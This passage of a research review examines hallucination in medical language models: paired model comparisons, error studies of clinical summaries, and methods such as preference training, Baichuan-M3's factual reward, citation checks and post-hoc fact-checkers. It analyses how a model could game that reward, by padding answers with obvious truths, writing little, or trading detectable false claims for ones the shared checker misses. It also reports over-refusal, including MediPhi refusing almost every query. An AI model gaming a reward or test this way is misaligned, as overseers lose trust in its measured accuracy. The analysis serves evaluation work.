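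Pan and colleagues found that models that reason at length before answering hallucinated on 68.7% of prompts, compared with 64.7% for other models, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. The reasoning models followed instructions better and gave less unsafe advice, but they made more logical errors and invented more references, because a false premise early in the reasoning carried through to the answer. Kim and colleagues' result is better evidence about the effect of reasoning itself, because they changed the prompt for the same model, while Pan and colleagues compared models that also differ in other ways.

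Google's own paired test, reported in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026), compared the answers MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B wrote to open-ended medical questions. Three physicians rated each answer. They rated 15.4% of MedGemma's answers as factually inaccurate and 18.5% of Gemma's, a relative reduction of about 17%. Of all the tests here, this one comes closest to measuring whether medical training reduces false statements in free text.

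The benefit could also be zero. The open-ended question set contains 130 questions, so the difference amounts to about four answers. Even if the three ratings of each answer were independent, the difference would be only slightly larger than one standard error. Google also developed the model it was testing. Sellergren and colleagues caution that raters may vary and that the results may not carry over to other uses.

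The gap is much larger on *MedHallu*, a benchmark of 10,000 question-answer pairs by Pandit, Xu and colleagues, in which a model has to tell a correct answer from a plausible false one. Sellergren and colleagues report that an outside group found MedGemma 4B scored 0.50 on the hardest questions and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.09. But recognising a false answer is a different task from avoiding one when writing. The questions also come from PubMedQA, whose training questions Google used to train MedGemma, so part of the lead may come from practice with similar material.

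The three comparisons agree with each other and with the independent test by Ha and colleagues, in which MedGemma wrote better research conclusions from memory than Gemma did. They are also compatible with MedGemma's poor result in the study by Kim and colleagues, because a medical model can be more reliable than its base model and still hallucinate far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

MedGemma's advantage contrasts with the losses of the science-tuned models. Its developers took unusual care to preserve general skills, keeping medical material to about 12% of the mixture when they added medical images to its pretraining. MedGemma scored only slightly lower than Gemma 3 on general benchmarks. This care and the use of a larger general model as a teacher may each have helped it avoid similar losses, but these comparisons cannot separate their effects.

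### False statements in the prompt

A model can also spread a false claim that someone else made. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* describes a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which researchers at the Mount Sinai Health System put more than 3.4 million queries containing false medical statements to 20 models. Some of the statements were in real discharge letters to which doctors had added one bad recommendation, such as drinking a glass of cold milk every day to soothe the oesophagus. Others were health myths from Reddit, and the rest were in invented cases that doctors had checked.

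GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, the lowest rate among models that gave usable answers. Several medical models did significantly worse, but GPT-4o is not the base model of any of them, so this is not a paired comparison. Gemma 3 4B, a small general model, also did poorly, accepting more than 60%, so size probably explains part of the difference.

MediPhi, another medical model, accepted none of the false statements, but only because it refused almost every query. Becker and colleagues saw a milder version of this in the model that declined to write many of the biographies.

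With plainly worded queries, models accepted 8.9% of the false statements from Reddit but 46.1% of those in clinical notes. An appeal to authority, such as a remark that a senior clinician had confirmed the statement, raised acceptance, as did a warning that ignoring the statement could have serious consequences. Most other bad arguments lowered acceptance. Adding that many people supported the statement reduced it by almost 20 percentage points on average.

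Training on clinical notes could make a model more likely to treat what they contain as true, since most statements in real notes are. This is only a guess, because the reported results do not separate models trained on notes from other models. In Ha and colleagues' test with reversed research abstracts, MedGemma was no better than Gemma at detecting that the claims were false.

A summary that repeats the advice about cold milk would be faithful to the discharge letter but not factual. The Mount Sinai study therefore measures whether models repeat errors in the record, not whether they add their own.

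### Medical images and commercial systems

In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, Cao and Peng (2026) asked ten models 1,000 questions about images, many with false premises or mismatched images. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, answered 27.0% correctly, compared with 64.2% for Qwen3-VL 4B, a general model of the same size. They matched the models by size but not by base model, so the gap does not isolate the effect of medical training. In *MedVH*, an earlier image benchmark, medical models also hallucinated more than general ones, although they did better on standard medical tasks.

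Newer comparisons involve commercial products for doctors. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* that tested two such products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on several medical benchmarks. This is not a paired comparison either. The products also combine a language model with other parts, such as a search system, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of medical training.

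heise online's *Medicine* reports a comparison in which physicians' judgements of safety showed no statistically significant difference between the answers of specialised and general systems. In their comments, however, the physicians often noted incomplete clinical content and omissions that affected safety, particularly in answers from OpenEvidence and from Google's AI Overview, a general search feature. The researchers suspect that the leading general models benefit from broader training data and faster development, and that these advantages can outweigh later specialisation in medicine.

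## What errors do clinicians still find in machine-written summaries?

Clinicians still find unsupported claims in machine-written summaries, and omissions even more often. In the two most detailed reviews, GPT-4 made roughly four unsupported claims for every ten documents. Neither review used a model with medical training, so their error rates are a baseline for judging adapted models.

### Notes from mock consultations

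Asgari and colleagues had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly changing the prompt or the steps around it. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript. They marked unsupported sentences in the note as hallucinations, and clinically relevant transcript sentences missing from the note as omissions. Errors counted as major if they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

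The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences (1.47% of the total), 84 of them major, and marked 1,712 transcript sentences (3.45%) as omissions, 286 of them major. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major (44% against 16.7%). But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

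Fabrications, which had no basis in the conversation, made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, which deny something relevant, such as "no fever" in the note for a patient who mentioned a fever. The rest mixed up separate topics (17%) or gave a cause that nobody had stated (10%).

Changing the prompt had a large effect. The table shows the number of errors in 25 notes for four of the set-ups.

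| Set-up | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised structured prompt | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| List of facts first, then the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Fixed fields, final version | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The revised prompt instructed the model to include important negative findings and to write "unknown" when the transcript didn't give a problem's status. It also dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death". Because several things changed at once, it isn't clear which of them helped. The fall from four major hallucinations to one could also be due to chance.

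The third set-up produced too many hallucinations for chance to explain. In it, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from those. The notes contained 54 hallucinations, including minor ones, which was more than a quarter of the study's total. The final version, which used fixed fields, produced three. If the notes were of average length, these counts correspond to about 7.5% and 0.4% of sentences. The 1.47% rate is therefore an average over good and bad set-ups, and a hospital using just one of them would probably see a different rate.

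That range is much wider than the differences between medical models and their base models in paired comparisons. But it runs from one of the worst set-ups to one of the best. Asgari and colleagues also developed and tested their prompts on the same small collection of consultations, so the best prompts might do less well on new patients.

All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and their first prompts came from the company's product. Outside doctors marked the errors, which reduces the risk of bias, but the company's senior clinicians settled disagreements.

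### Summaries of emergency visits

For *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 real visits by adults to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). None of the visits led to hospital admission. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, in versions from June 2023 without extra medical training, summarised the emergency doctor's note from each visit. The researchers instructed the models not to add anything that was missing from the note.

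Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary. They called a statement an inaccuracy if the note contradicted it and a hallucination if the correct information was nowhere in the note. The table shows the percentage of summaries with each result.

| Result | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hallucination | 42 | 64 |
| At least one omission | 47 | 50 |
| At least one inaccuracy | 10 | 36 |
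| No errors of any kind | 33 | 10 |

An emergency physician then scored the potential harm of each of GPT-4's errors from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The mean score was 0.57. Hallucinations averaged 0.42, omissions 0.67, and inaccuracies 0.70.

The reviewers' comments add up to 122 errors in the 100 summaries. Despite the low average score, three of these errors scored 4 or more, meaning at least a potential for permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency response for a stroke, and another left out a patient's measured eye pressure. The third error was a hallucination that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. These scores are one doctor's judgement.

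The study's setup partly caused the stroke hallucination. UCSF had used software to remove identifying details from the notes, and it sometimes removed medical words too. GPT-4 filled these gaps with guesses, which account for 15 of its 48 hallucinations. A hospital's original records would not have these gaps.

Williams and colleagues calculate that 47% of GPT-4's summaries would be free of errors if neither these guesses nor invented follow-up advice counted as errors. Excluding the guesses is fair, but a hospital using GPT-4 would still get the invented advice.

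Rates of 1.47% and 42% look very different, mainly because the first is a share of sentences and the second a share of whole summaries. Asgari and colleagues, who counted contradictions as hallucinations, found 191 hallucinations in 450 notes, or 0.42 per note. GPT-4's 100 emergency summaries contained 48 hallucinations and 10 inaccuracies, or 0.43 errors per summary after excluding the 15 guesses at removed words. The tasks differ, so the close match is partly luck, but the two studies' results don't conflict on how reliable GPT-4 was.

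### Invented plans

In both studies, errors were concentrated in the plan, the part of the document that covers treatment, tests and follow-up. Asgari and colleagues report that major hallucinations were most common there (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). These percentages appear to be shares of all 191 hallucinations, which would mean the plan contained about 40 of the 84 major ones.

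In the emergency summaries, 27 of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations concerned what should happen after the visit. Eleven were specialist outpatient appointments that nobody had arranged, such as rheumatology and neurology follow-up. Seven were warnings about when to return to the emergency department, and the other nine were about medicines, family doctors or other instructions. Apart from the guesses at removed words, only six hallucinations concerned the patient's symptoms, diagnosis or treatment during the visit.

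A likely reason is that such documents nearly always end with a plan. When the source contains little about a plan, the most probable text is whatever doctors usually advise. Williams and colleagues found that the invented advice was often appropriate for the patient's condition. But a patient could wait for an appointment that doesn't exist, and the next doctor could assume that a specialist is already involved. Training a model on medical text might make the invented plan more suitable but not more faithful to the source, because the treating doctor still wouldn't have made that plan.

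Omissions were concentrated in the physical examination and the history of the complaint. A fifth of GPT-4's emergency summaries left out a physical examination finding, such as a cut or a heart murmur, and a tenth left out part of the history. A reviewer with little time could therefore check the plan for additions, and the examination and history for omissions.

### Tools that read the whole record

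Each emergency summary was based on a single note, and the notes had a median length of about 800 words. Whole records are harder to summarize. MDedge reports that in 2024 Mendel, a clinical AI company, found at least one hallucination in almost every summary that GPT-4o or Llama 3 wrote of patients' medical records. One serious type of error was stating that a patient had no known drug allergies when the patient did have some.

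Hospitals now have summarising tools inside their record software. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who evaluated one at a group of seven hospitals. The tool comes from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. The article does not name the underlying model or mention any medical training.

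The researchers broke 706 summaries into small factual claims. An automatic detector checked 40,452 claims from 671 of the summaries and flagged 11.79% as hallucinations, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary. The "twelve percent" in the title is the share of claims flagged. If errors fell at random, nearly every summary would contain at least one.

A detector made these judgements rather than clinicians, so the figure is not directly comparable with those from expert review. The researchers tested the detector on five further summaries, and it agreed with physicians on all but nine of 295 claims (96.95%). If those summaries were typical, the rate would still be close to 9% even if all nine disagreements were false alarms. However, five summaries are a small basis for judging the other 671. The detector's strictness also matters, since Vachhani and colleagues changed a hallucination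 rate almost fourfold just by changing what the judge would accept.

The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the patients' available notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. Some selection is reasonable because much of a medical record is copied text, but a summary can't include a fact from a note that the tool never read. The tool was also inconsistent: when the researchers had it summarise the same material again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning. A doctor who checks one version therefore can't assume that the next will be equally sound.

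In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little checking. Given the flagged errors, 45.9% seems high.

### Errors that doctors leave in

Hospitals usually rely on a doctor to correct a draft before signing it. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that tested how well this works. Researchers at a paediatric emergency department randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had drafts from the model. Yesil doesn't report which model it was or whether it had medical training.

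Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. That left 20 errors of these two types in the 58 signed documents, or about one for every three patients.

The numbers are small, but a gap between 82% and 27% is too wide to be chance alone. An addition such as an appointment nobody planned stands out to the doctor who saw the child, but a wrong expansion replaces something that was in the record with a plausible phrase, so the sentence looks familiar.

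Reviewers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a fairly common problem. When an event has not occurred in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/n, or about 5% for the 58 drafts from the model.

Abbreviations also caused errors in a tool that advises primary care clinicians in Nairobi. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers found hallucinated content in 50 of the tool's 1,469 responses (3.4%). The paper attributes 14 of the 50 to misidentified drugs or wrongly expanded acronyms. In one case, the model read "FGC" (fair general condition) as "female genital circumcision".

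The errors that doctors overlook most often are therefore among those that training a model on medical text should, in theory, prevent. But on Jeong and colleagues' three clinical-note tasks, two of which involved abbreviations, medical models did worse than their base models more often than they did better. Abbreviations also vary between hospitals, so a model might need training on local notes, or just a list of local abbreviations.

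Polished writing may make errors harder to notice. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, tested another Epic tool on 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Residents had ten minutes to review each record and three minutes to edit a draft. They changed 32% of the characters in the tool's drafts and 45% in drafts by doctors. Yet attending physicians, who are more senior, found more inaccuracies in the tool's drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The result fits automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes, but the residents may just have run out of time. Either way, a hospital can't take a small number of edits as proof that a draft is good.

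Doctors can also misjudge these tools. Stanford (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received machine-written discharge summaries by email every morning. TechTarget reports that more than 65% of the clinicians thought the system saved them time, and nearly a third thought it saved over 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant. If doctors can misjudge their own time by this much, a favourable survey is weak evidence that a tool's summaries are accurate.

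### The limits of expert review

Researchers' own reviewers can also miss errors, which makes the published error rates too low. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 per note to check about 29 sentences of the note against the transcript and about 110 sentences of the transcript against the note. Their software highlighted the closest match for each passage, but paying per note gave the doctors an incentive to work quickly.

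A second reviewer helps. If each reviewer independently catches a share s of the errors, two together catch

1 − (1 − s)²

If each reviewer catches 82% of errors (s = 82%), the rate at which the paediatric doctors removed unsupported additions, two reviewers would catch 97%. At 27%, the rate for abbreviations, they would catch 47%. Paid reviewers looking for errors should do better than doctors at work, but the same kinds of error will probably be hardest for both groups. Two reviewers are also likely to miss the same errors, so adding a second will help less than the formula suggests.

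Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. Williams and colleagues report that their residents initially agreed on 93.6% of judgements about hallucinations, 95.8% about inaccuracies and 91.9% about omissions. These figures look high partly because each resident judged ten parts of every summary, and most parts had no error. The reported significance test implies about 2,000 judgements for each type of error, across both models. At 6.4%, the residents would have disagreed about hallucinations roughly 128 times, which is more than the 106 summaries, out of 200, that were finally classed as containing a hallucination.

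The residents resolved these cases by discussion, with a senior physician if necessary, so the final figures are more reliable than either resident's first marks. But another pair might have settled on a rate well above or below 42%. Standard rating forms may help, and *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents one for doctors reviewing machine-written summaries.

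Many reviews also lack a human-written summary for comparison. Williams and colleagues did not have doctors summarise the same 100 visits, so their study can't show whether 42% is better or worse than usual practice. Asgari and colleagues included some notes written by clinicians. Major hallucinations were slightly more common in these than in GPT-4's notes with the revised prompt, but there were fewer omissions.

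A larger comparison, also from UCSF, gave a similar result for hallucinations. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 attending physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays of three to six days without knowing whether a doctor or a language model had written them. They found no difference in overall quality and had no clear preference. The model's summaries contained more omissions and inaccuracies, but the doctors' were just as likely to contain hallucinations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. Some of the hallucinations were probably true facts missing from the notes, as in Van Veen and colleagues' comparison with experts.

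The most recent report is more favourable to machine-written summaries. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that drafts generated from hospital records reduced safety risks, whereas hurried doctors often wrote incomplete summaries. An error rate that looks unacceptable by itself may still be lower than that of a ward's current summaries, particularly for omissions.

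### Expert reviews of adapted systems

Clinicians have also reviewed a few adapted systems, though most of these reviews rate quality and do not count errors. Y-KNOT-EDN, from 2025, writes emergency discharge notes at a 2,400-bed hospital in South Korea, and its developers instruction-tuned it on the hospital's own records. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians wrote notes for the same 50 test cases with and without its help. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports the average ratings out of 5:

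| Quality | Doctor alone | Doctor with Y-KNOT-EDN |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.38 |
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.23 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.17 |

The system's unedited drafts scored 4.34 for completeness, so the doctors' editing made them slightly less complete. The doctors may have cut material they thought unnecessary, but the lower score is another reason to compare the draft with the signed version instead of assuming that review improves everything.

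Fixed rules, not the model, added the standard patient advice to these notes. This reduces the risk of invented instructions, which made up many of GPT-4's hallucinations in the UCSF emergency summaries. It also means the ratings cannot be credited to fine-tuning alone. The study did not compare the system with its base model.

Hartman and colleagues' fine-tuned system also relied partly on fixed rules. Physicians rated its emergency handoff notes 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety, compared with 4.50 for notes written by doctors. The gap was smallest for completeness, at 4.00 compared with 4.16.

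The closest thing to a test of medical training comes from the reports on removing blood clots in stroke patients. After fine-tuning on such reports, the four models with the best overlap scores hallucinated at rates of 23% to 25%, according to *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*. They included the medical model BioMistral and its base model, Mistral 7B Instruct, though possibly not the same version that BioMistral was built on. BioMistral's earlier training on medical papers therefore changed its hallucination rate by at most two percentage points.

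Most of the errors were specific to the task. Naming the wrong side of the body accounted for 45% of the hallucinations, and misnaming the reopened vessel for another 31%. These terms recur often in the reports, and the models combined them incorrectly. BioMistral also twice gave the wrong time from the start of the procedure to restored blood flow. General medical knowledge does not help with such errors, because only the report contains the side, vessel and time for a particular patient.

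## Which methods aimed at unsupported claims reduce them?

One developer reports that rewarding factual accuracy during training roughly halved the false claims in its medical model's answers. Retrieval gives a model evidence, but the sources it cites can still fail to support many of its statements. In tests, checking the text afterwards catches most errors but also flags some true statements.

General training on medical text makes that text more probable whether or not its claims have support. The methods in this section instead take support for a claim into account in the training, the prompt or a later check. Hegselmann and colleagues took a related approach by cleaning the reference summaries.

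### Training on pairs of answers

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. To reduce unsupported claims, developers pair a supported answer (y⁺) with an unsupported one (y⁻). A common version, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−ln σ( β [ ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, π equals π₀, so the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69. If the supported answer then becomes ten times as probable and the unsupported one a tenth as probable, the penalty falls to 0.49 when β = 0.1. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which only makes good answers more probable, this method also makes bad ones less probable.

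In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small general model. They used 21,000 pairs of answers from HaluEval, a general benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers. On 4,500 other prompts, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 85.5% to 37.7%.

The classifier that made these judgements was also trained on HaluEval, so the test is not independent, as Chundru and Biswas acknowledge. The classifier may not have been checking facts. When they removed the source text, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on question answering dropped only from 0.97 to 0.96. They suggest that the hallucinated answers contained implausible names and numbers, but the classifier could also have been recognising ChatGPT's style, in which case the training may partly have taught Qwen to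 write less like ChatGPT. The classifier did need the source for summaries, where its score fell from 0.96 to 0.73 without it. Chundru and Biswas don't report whether the trained model gave shorter answers or refused more often.

The classifier also did hardly better than chance on medical text. It scored 0.515 at separating supported from contradicted claims in SciFact, a set of biomedical claims paired with evidence, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A general classifier fine-tuned on 484 SciFact examples reached 0.58. PubMedBERT, a classifier pretrained on biomedical papers, reached 0.81 after fine-tuning on the same examples. The test had only 106 claims, but the gap suggests that medical training may help a model check claims even where it does little to help a model write them.

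### A reward for factual accuracy

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model with 235 billion weights that the Chinese company Baichuan Intelligence trained this way.

The company had trained its previous model, Baichuan-M2, by rewarding it for meeting a list of criteria for a good medical answer. Once the model met the common criteria, it could gain further points only by adding rarer clinical details, which increased the risk of hallucination. For M3, the company therefore added a fact-checker. A small model splits each answer into separate claims, and a second model searches guidelines and other medical sources until it has enough evidence to label each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

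The simplest penalty would be the share of claims that fail this check, but a model can lower that share without correcting anything. If 2 of 20 claims are false, adding 20 obvious truths halves the rate from 10% to 5%. The model can also write very little. To discourage padding, the developers merged claims that repeat each other and gave more weight to claims that closely match a whole sentence of the answer. To discourage overly cautious answers, they made the size of the penalty depend on how good the answer otherwise is:

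reward = T − λU, where λ = σ( 10 (T − 0.85) / 0.2 )

T is the score for meeting the medical criteria, from 0 to 1, and U is the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain. When T is 0.75, λ is under 0.01, so such claims incur almost no penalty. λ rises to 0.5 when T is 0.85 and to 0.99 when T is 0.95. This is meant to let the model become good at the task before its errors are penalized.

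These changes only partly close the loopholes. Merging removes repetition, but a series of different, obviously true statements would still dilute the penalty. The weights also measure similarity of wording rather than medical importance, so a wrong dose in a long sentence could count for less than a harmless remark in its own sentence.

The developers compared M3 with a version trained without the factual reward, which makes this a fairer test than most comparisons of medical models. The table shows results on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with detailed marking criteria. The weighted rate counts an uncertain claim as half a refuted one. M3's rate of 3.5% comes from the report, and the other values are calculated with the same formula.

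| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims (%) | Uncertain claims (%) | Weighted rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45 | 2.07 | 3.5 |
| M3 without the factual reward | 66.2 | 4.68 | 3.64 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37 | 2.78 | 3.8 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73 | 5.43 | 8.4 |

The factual reward cut refuted claims by 48% and uncertain claims by 43%, a much larger effect than medical training in general had in Google's comparison of MedGemma with Gemma. The reward also lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points.

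M3's lead over GPT-5.2-High, a general model, is less clear. GPT-5.2-High had slightly fewer refuted claims, and M3 leads only because it had fewer uncertain ones. In this comparison, a medical model trained with a reward meant to reduce false claims roughly matched a leading general model.

In a separate test of the claim-splitting step, the small model extracted about 47 claims per text. If HealthBench answers contain that many, the 2.45% rate with the factual reward still means slightly more than one refuted claim per answer, compared with about two without the reward.

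The hallucination rate and the HealthBench score both depended heavily on the choice of penalty. In another experiment, which started from a partly trained model, rewarding only the medical criteria raised the hallucination rate to about 8%. A fixed penalty for false claims lowered the rate but also greatly reduced the HealthBench score. With the adjustable penalty, the rate fell to about 3.5% and the score ended at roughly 0.665, compared with 0.68 with no penalty.

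Widespread refusals or large omissions would probably have lowered the HealthBench score, because answers lose points for leaving out what the criteria require, but smaller changes could go unnoticed. The report doesn't give answer lengths, claim counts or refusal rates for the versions with and without the factual reward, so we can't tell whether part of the gain came from writing fewer risky claims or more safe ones.

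### When the training checker also grades the model

A more serious problem is that the hallucination test uses largely the same fact-checker as the training. For the test, the developers replaced the small claim-splitting model with GPT-5 and ran fresh searches instead of reusing stored results. These are improvements, since the small model had found only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found. But if the checker tends to accept some kind of false claim, the training won't discourage such claims and the test won't detect them.

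Suppose a model makes 100 false claims and the checker detects 80 of them. Training then removes half of the 80 and none of the other 20. The measured number falls by 50%, from 80 to 40, while the true number falls by 40%, from 100 to 60. The difference would be larger if the model learned to replace false claims that the checker detects with false claims that it misses.

The checker may miss some dose errors. To save time during training, the system stored its verdicts and reused them for claims with similar meanings, and by the end it could reuse a verdict about 80% of the time. *Baichuan-M3* acknowledges that claims with slightly different doses could be treated as the same, and relies on the merging and weighting of claims to limit the effect. Fresh searches in the test should catch some of these errors. But the report doesn't measure how often doctors agree with the checker's verdicts,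 which would be the most useful evidence of its accuracy.

The developers also try to explain why the reward works. They probed what the model had stored about a topic and compared it with what the model wrote. After training with the factual reward, 44.9% of the model's refuted claims matched what it had stored, a higher share than before. They conclude that the training mainly stopped the model from contradicting what it already knew, rather than teaching it new facts. They also describe the remaining errors as mostly honest mistakes, although 44.9% is less than half. If the main conclusion is right, training on more medical text would not have had the same effect.

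Later versions add retrieval. TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model M3 Plus with “Evidence Anchoring” Technology* (2026) reports the company's claim of a 2.6% hallucination rate for M3 Plus, and *Baichuan-M4* (2026) gives 3.3% for the next generation. These figures may come from different tests, so they don't show that M4 is worse than M3 Plus. All of them come from the company, and they measure factuality in answers to medical questions, not faithfulness to a patient's notes.

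### Learning to reject false requests

Fine-tuning can also target a single behaviour. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) studied requests that depend on a false medical premise. One example is a request for a note telling people that a brand-name painkiller has new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead, even though both are the same drug. A model that can identify them as the same drug should refuse, but many models wrote the note.

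The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on examples of such requests paired with suitable refusals. Afterwards, the two models rejected 99% to 100% of requests for medical misinformation and did about as well as before on general and medical benchmarks. The models already had the relevant drug knowledge, so here too training changed how they used it.

This result is narrower than a reduction in unsupported claims. In these requests the user supplies the false claim, and the model should refuse. When a doctor asks for a summary of a real patient's notes, the request is legitimate, but the model may add a false claim. A model could reject every misleading request about painkillers and still write a discharge summary that includes an appointment nobody had arranged. The rejection rate also counts requests, so it doesn't show how many false claims remain in the answers the model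 writes.

The main side effect to look for is refusal of reasonable requests. Ordinary benchmark scores are a weak test of this because most benchmark questions contain no suspicious premise. If 5 of every 1,000 requests ask for misinformation, a model that rejects all five but also wrongly rejects 2% of the others will refuse about 20 legitimate requests. MediPhi, which refused almost every query in the Mount Sinai study, is an extreme case.

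### Retrieval and the sources it cites

Errors can enter at each step of retrieval. The search can miss the best document, the document may concern a different kind of patient, or the model may add a claim from memory and cite one of the documents for it.

SourceCheckup, a 2024 evaluation from Stanford, split answers to medical questions into statements and checked each against the sources cited for it. About 30% of the statements by GPT-4 with retrieval lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The unsupported statements must cluster in some answers, because if they were spread at random, 83% of answers with five statements would contain at least one.

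The 30% rate is not comparable with the rates of a few per cent for Baichuan's models, because SourceCheckup tested whether the cited source supports a statement, while Baichuan's checker could search for support anywhere. A statement can be true and still have the wrong citation, but a citation that doesn't support the statement wastes the time of a doctor who wants to confirm an answer and can give false confidence.

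Newer models still make citation errors. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a preprint in which Shin, Lee and colleagues had three general models write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search on. They compared all 8,050 references with PubMed, the main public index of medical papers. The share of problematic references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Topics with many publications had about as many errors as topics with few.

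Only 0.6% of the errors were invented papers. In 77%, the reference had a real PubMed number that belonged to a different article. Yesil Science interprets this as citing real papers for claims they don't contain, but the model may have based the sentence on the right paper and copied or generated the wrong number for it. The study therefore shows that many references were unreliable, but it doesn't show that up to 30% of the medical claims were false.

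The change in the type of error matters for anyone checking references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit that found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Checking only for fabricated papers would have missed more than 99% of the errors in Shin and colleagues' study. CiteVal also misses errors in references to real papers, because it checks only that a cited title exists.

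Shin and colleagues also tested chain-of-verification, in which a language model runs a series of checks on a finished draft. In a test limited to cardiology, with 270 references that experts had judged, the method caught 60 of the 62 problematic ones and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 208 sound ones. Deleting every flagged reference would cut GPT-5.5's share of problematic references from 11.5% to about 0.4%, but it would not fix the sentences that relied on them.

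Baichuan's newer models are trained to make sources easier to check. According to TMTPost, M3 Plus links each medical conclusion to the relevant paragraph of a paper. *Baichuan-M4* reports a citation precision of 90 out of 100 for M4, compared with 43.8 to 55.9 for other systems, on the company's own set of 657 questions. This score also penalises redundant evidence, so M4's lead may come partly from citing fewer sources. The same document warns that cited evidence may not fully support M4's conclusion, may not apply to the patient or may conflict with newer guidelines.

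### Checking the finished text

A separate checker can examine a summary written by any model. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, combined such a checker with domain adaptation. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on 26,104 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. The checker breaks the generated summary and the patient's record into short statements and compares them using fixed tests for negation, dates, numbers and logical implication, along with a measure of similarity in meaning.

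The separate test for numbers matters because a measure of meaning can rate "50 mg" and "500 mg" as almost identical. Fixed rules also avoid some of the circularity in Baichuan's test, because a checker that doesn't use a language model is less likely to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text. Other medical checkers do use language models. VeriFact compares each claim with passages from the patient's record, and MedVAL uses a model trained to compare a medical text with its source and grade the errors.

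Zeba and colleagues report that their checker had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82 on 3,786 statements from 104 summaries. If these scores are for detecting unsupported claims, then for every 100 unsupported claims the checker would catch 82 and wrongly flag about 10 supported ones. The scores measure the checker's accuracy, so they don't show how many unsupported claims the summaries contained or whether fine-tuning reduced them. The summariser's ROUGE-1 of 0.58 and BERTScore of 0.91 don't show this either, because they measure resemblance to a reference.

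Zeba and colleagues also describe a much larger effect from CHECK, which combines curated clinical databases with classifiers that detect likely hallucinations. CHECK lowered the hallucination rate on questions about clinical trials from 31% to 0.3%. A curated database probably suits such questions because the answer is in a known document. Summaries of long patient records are harder, since the evidence may be scattered across many notes or missing.

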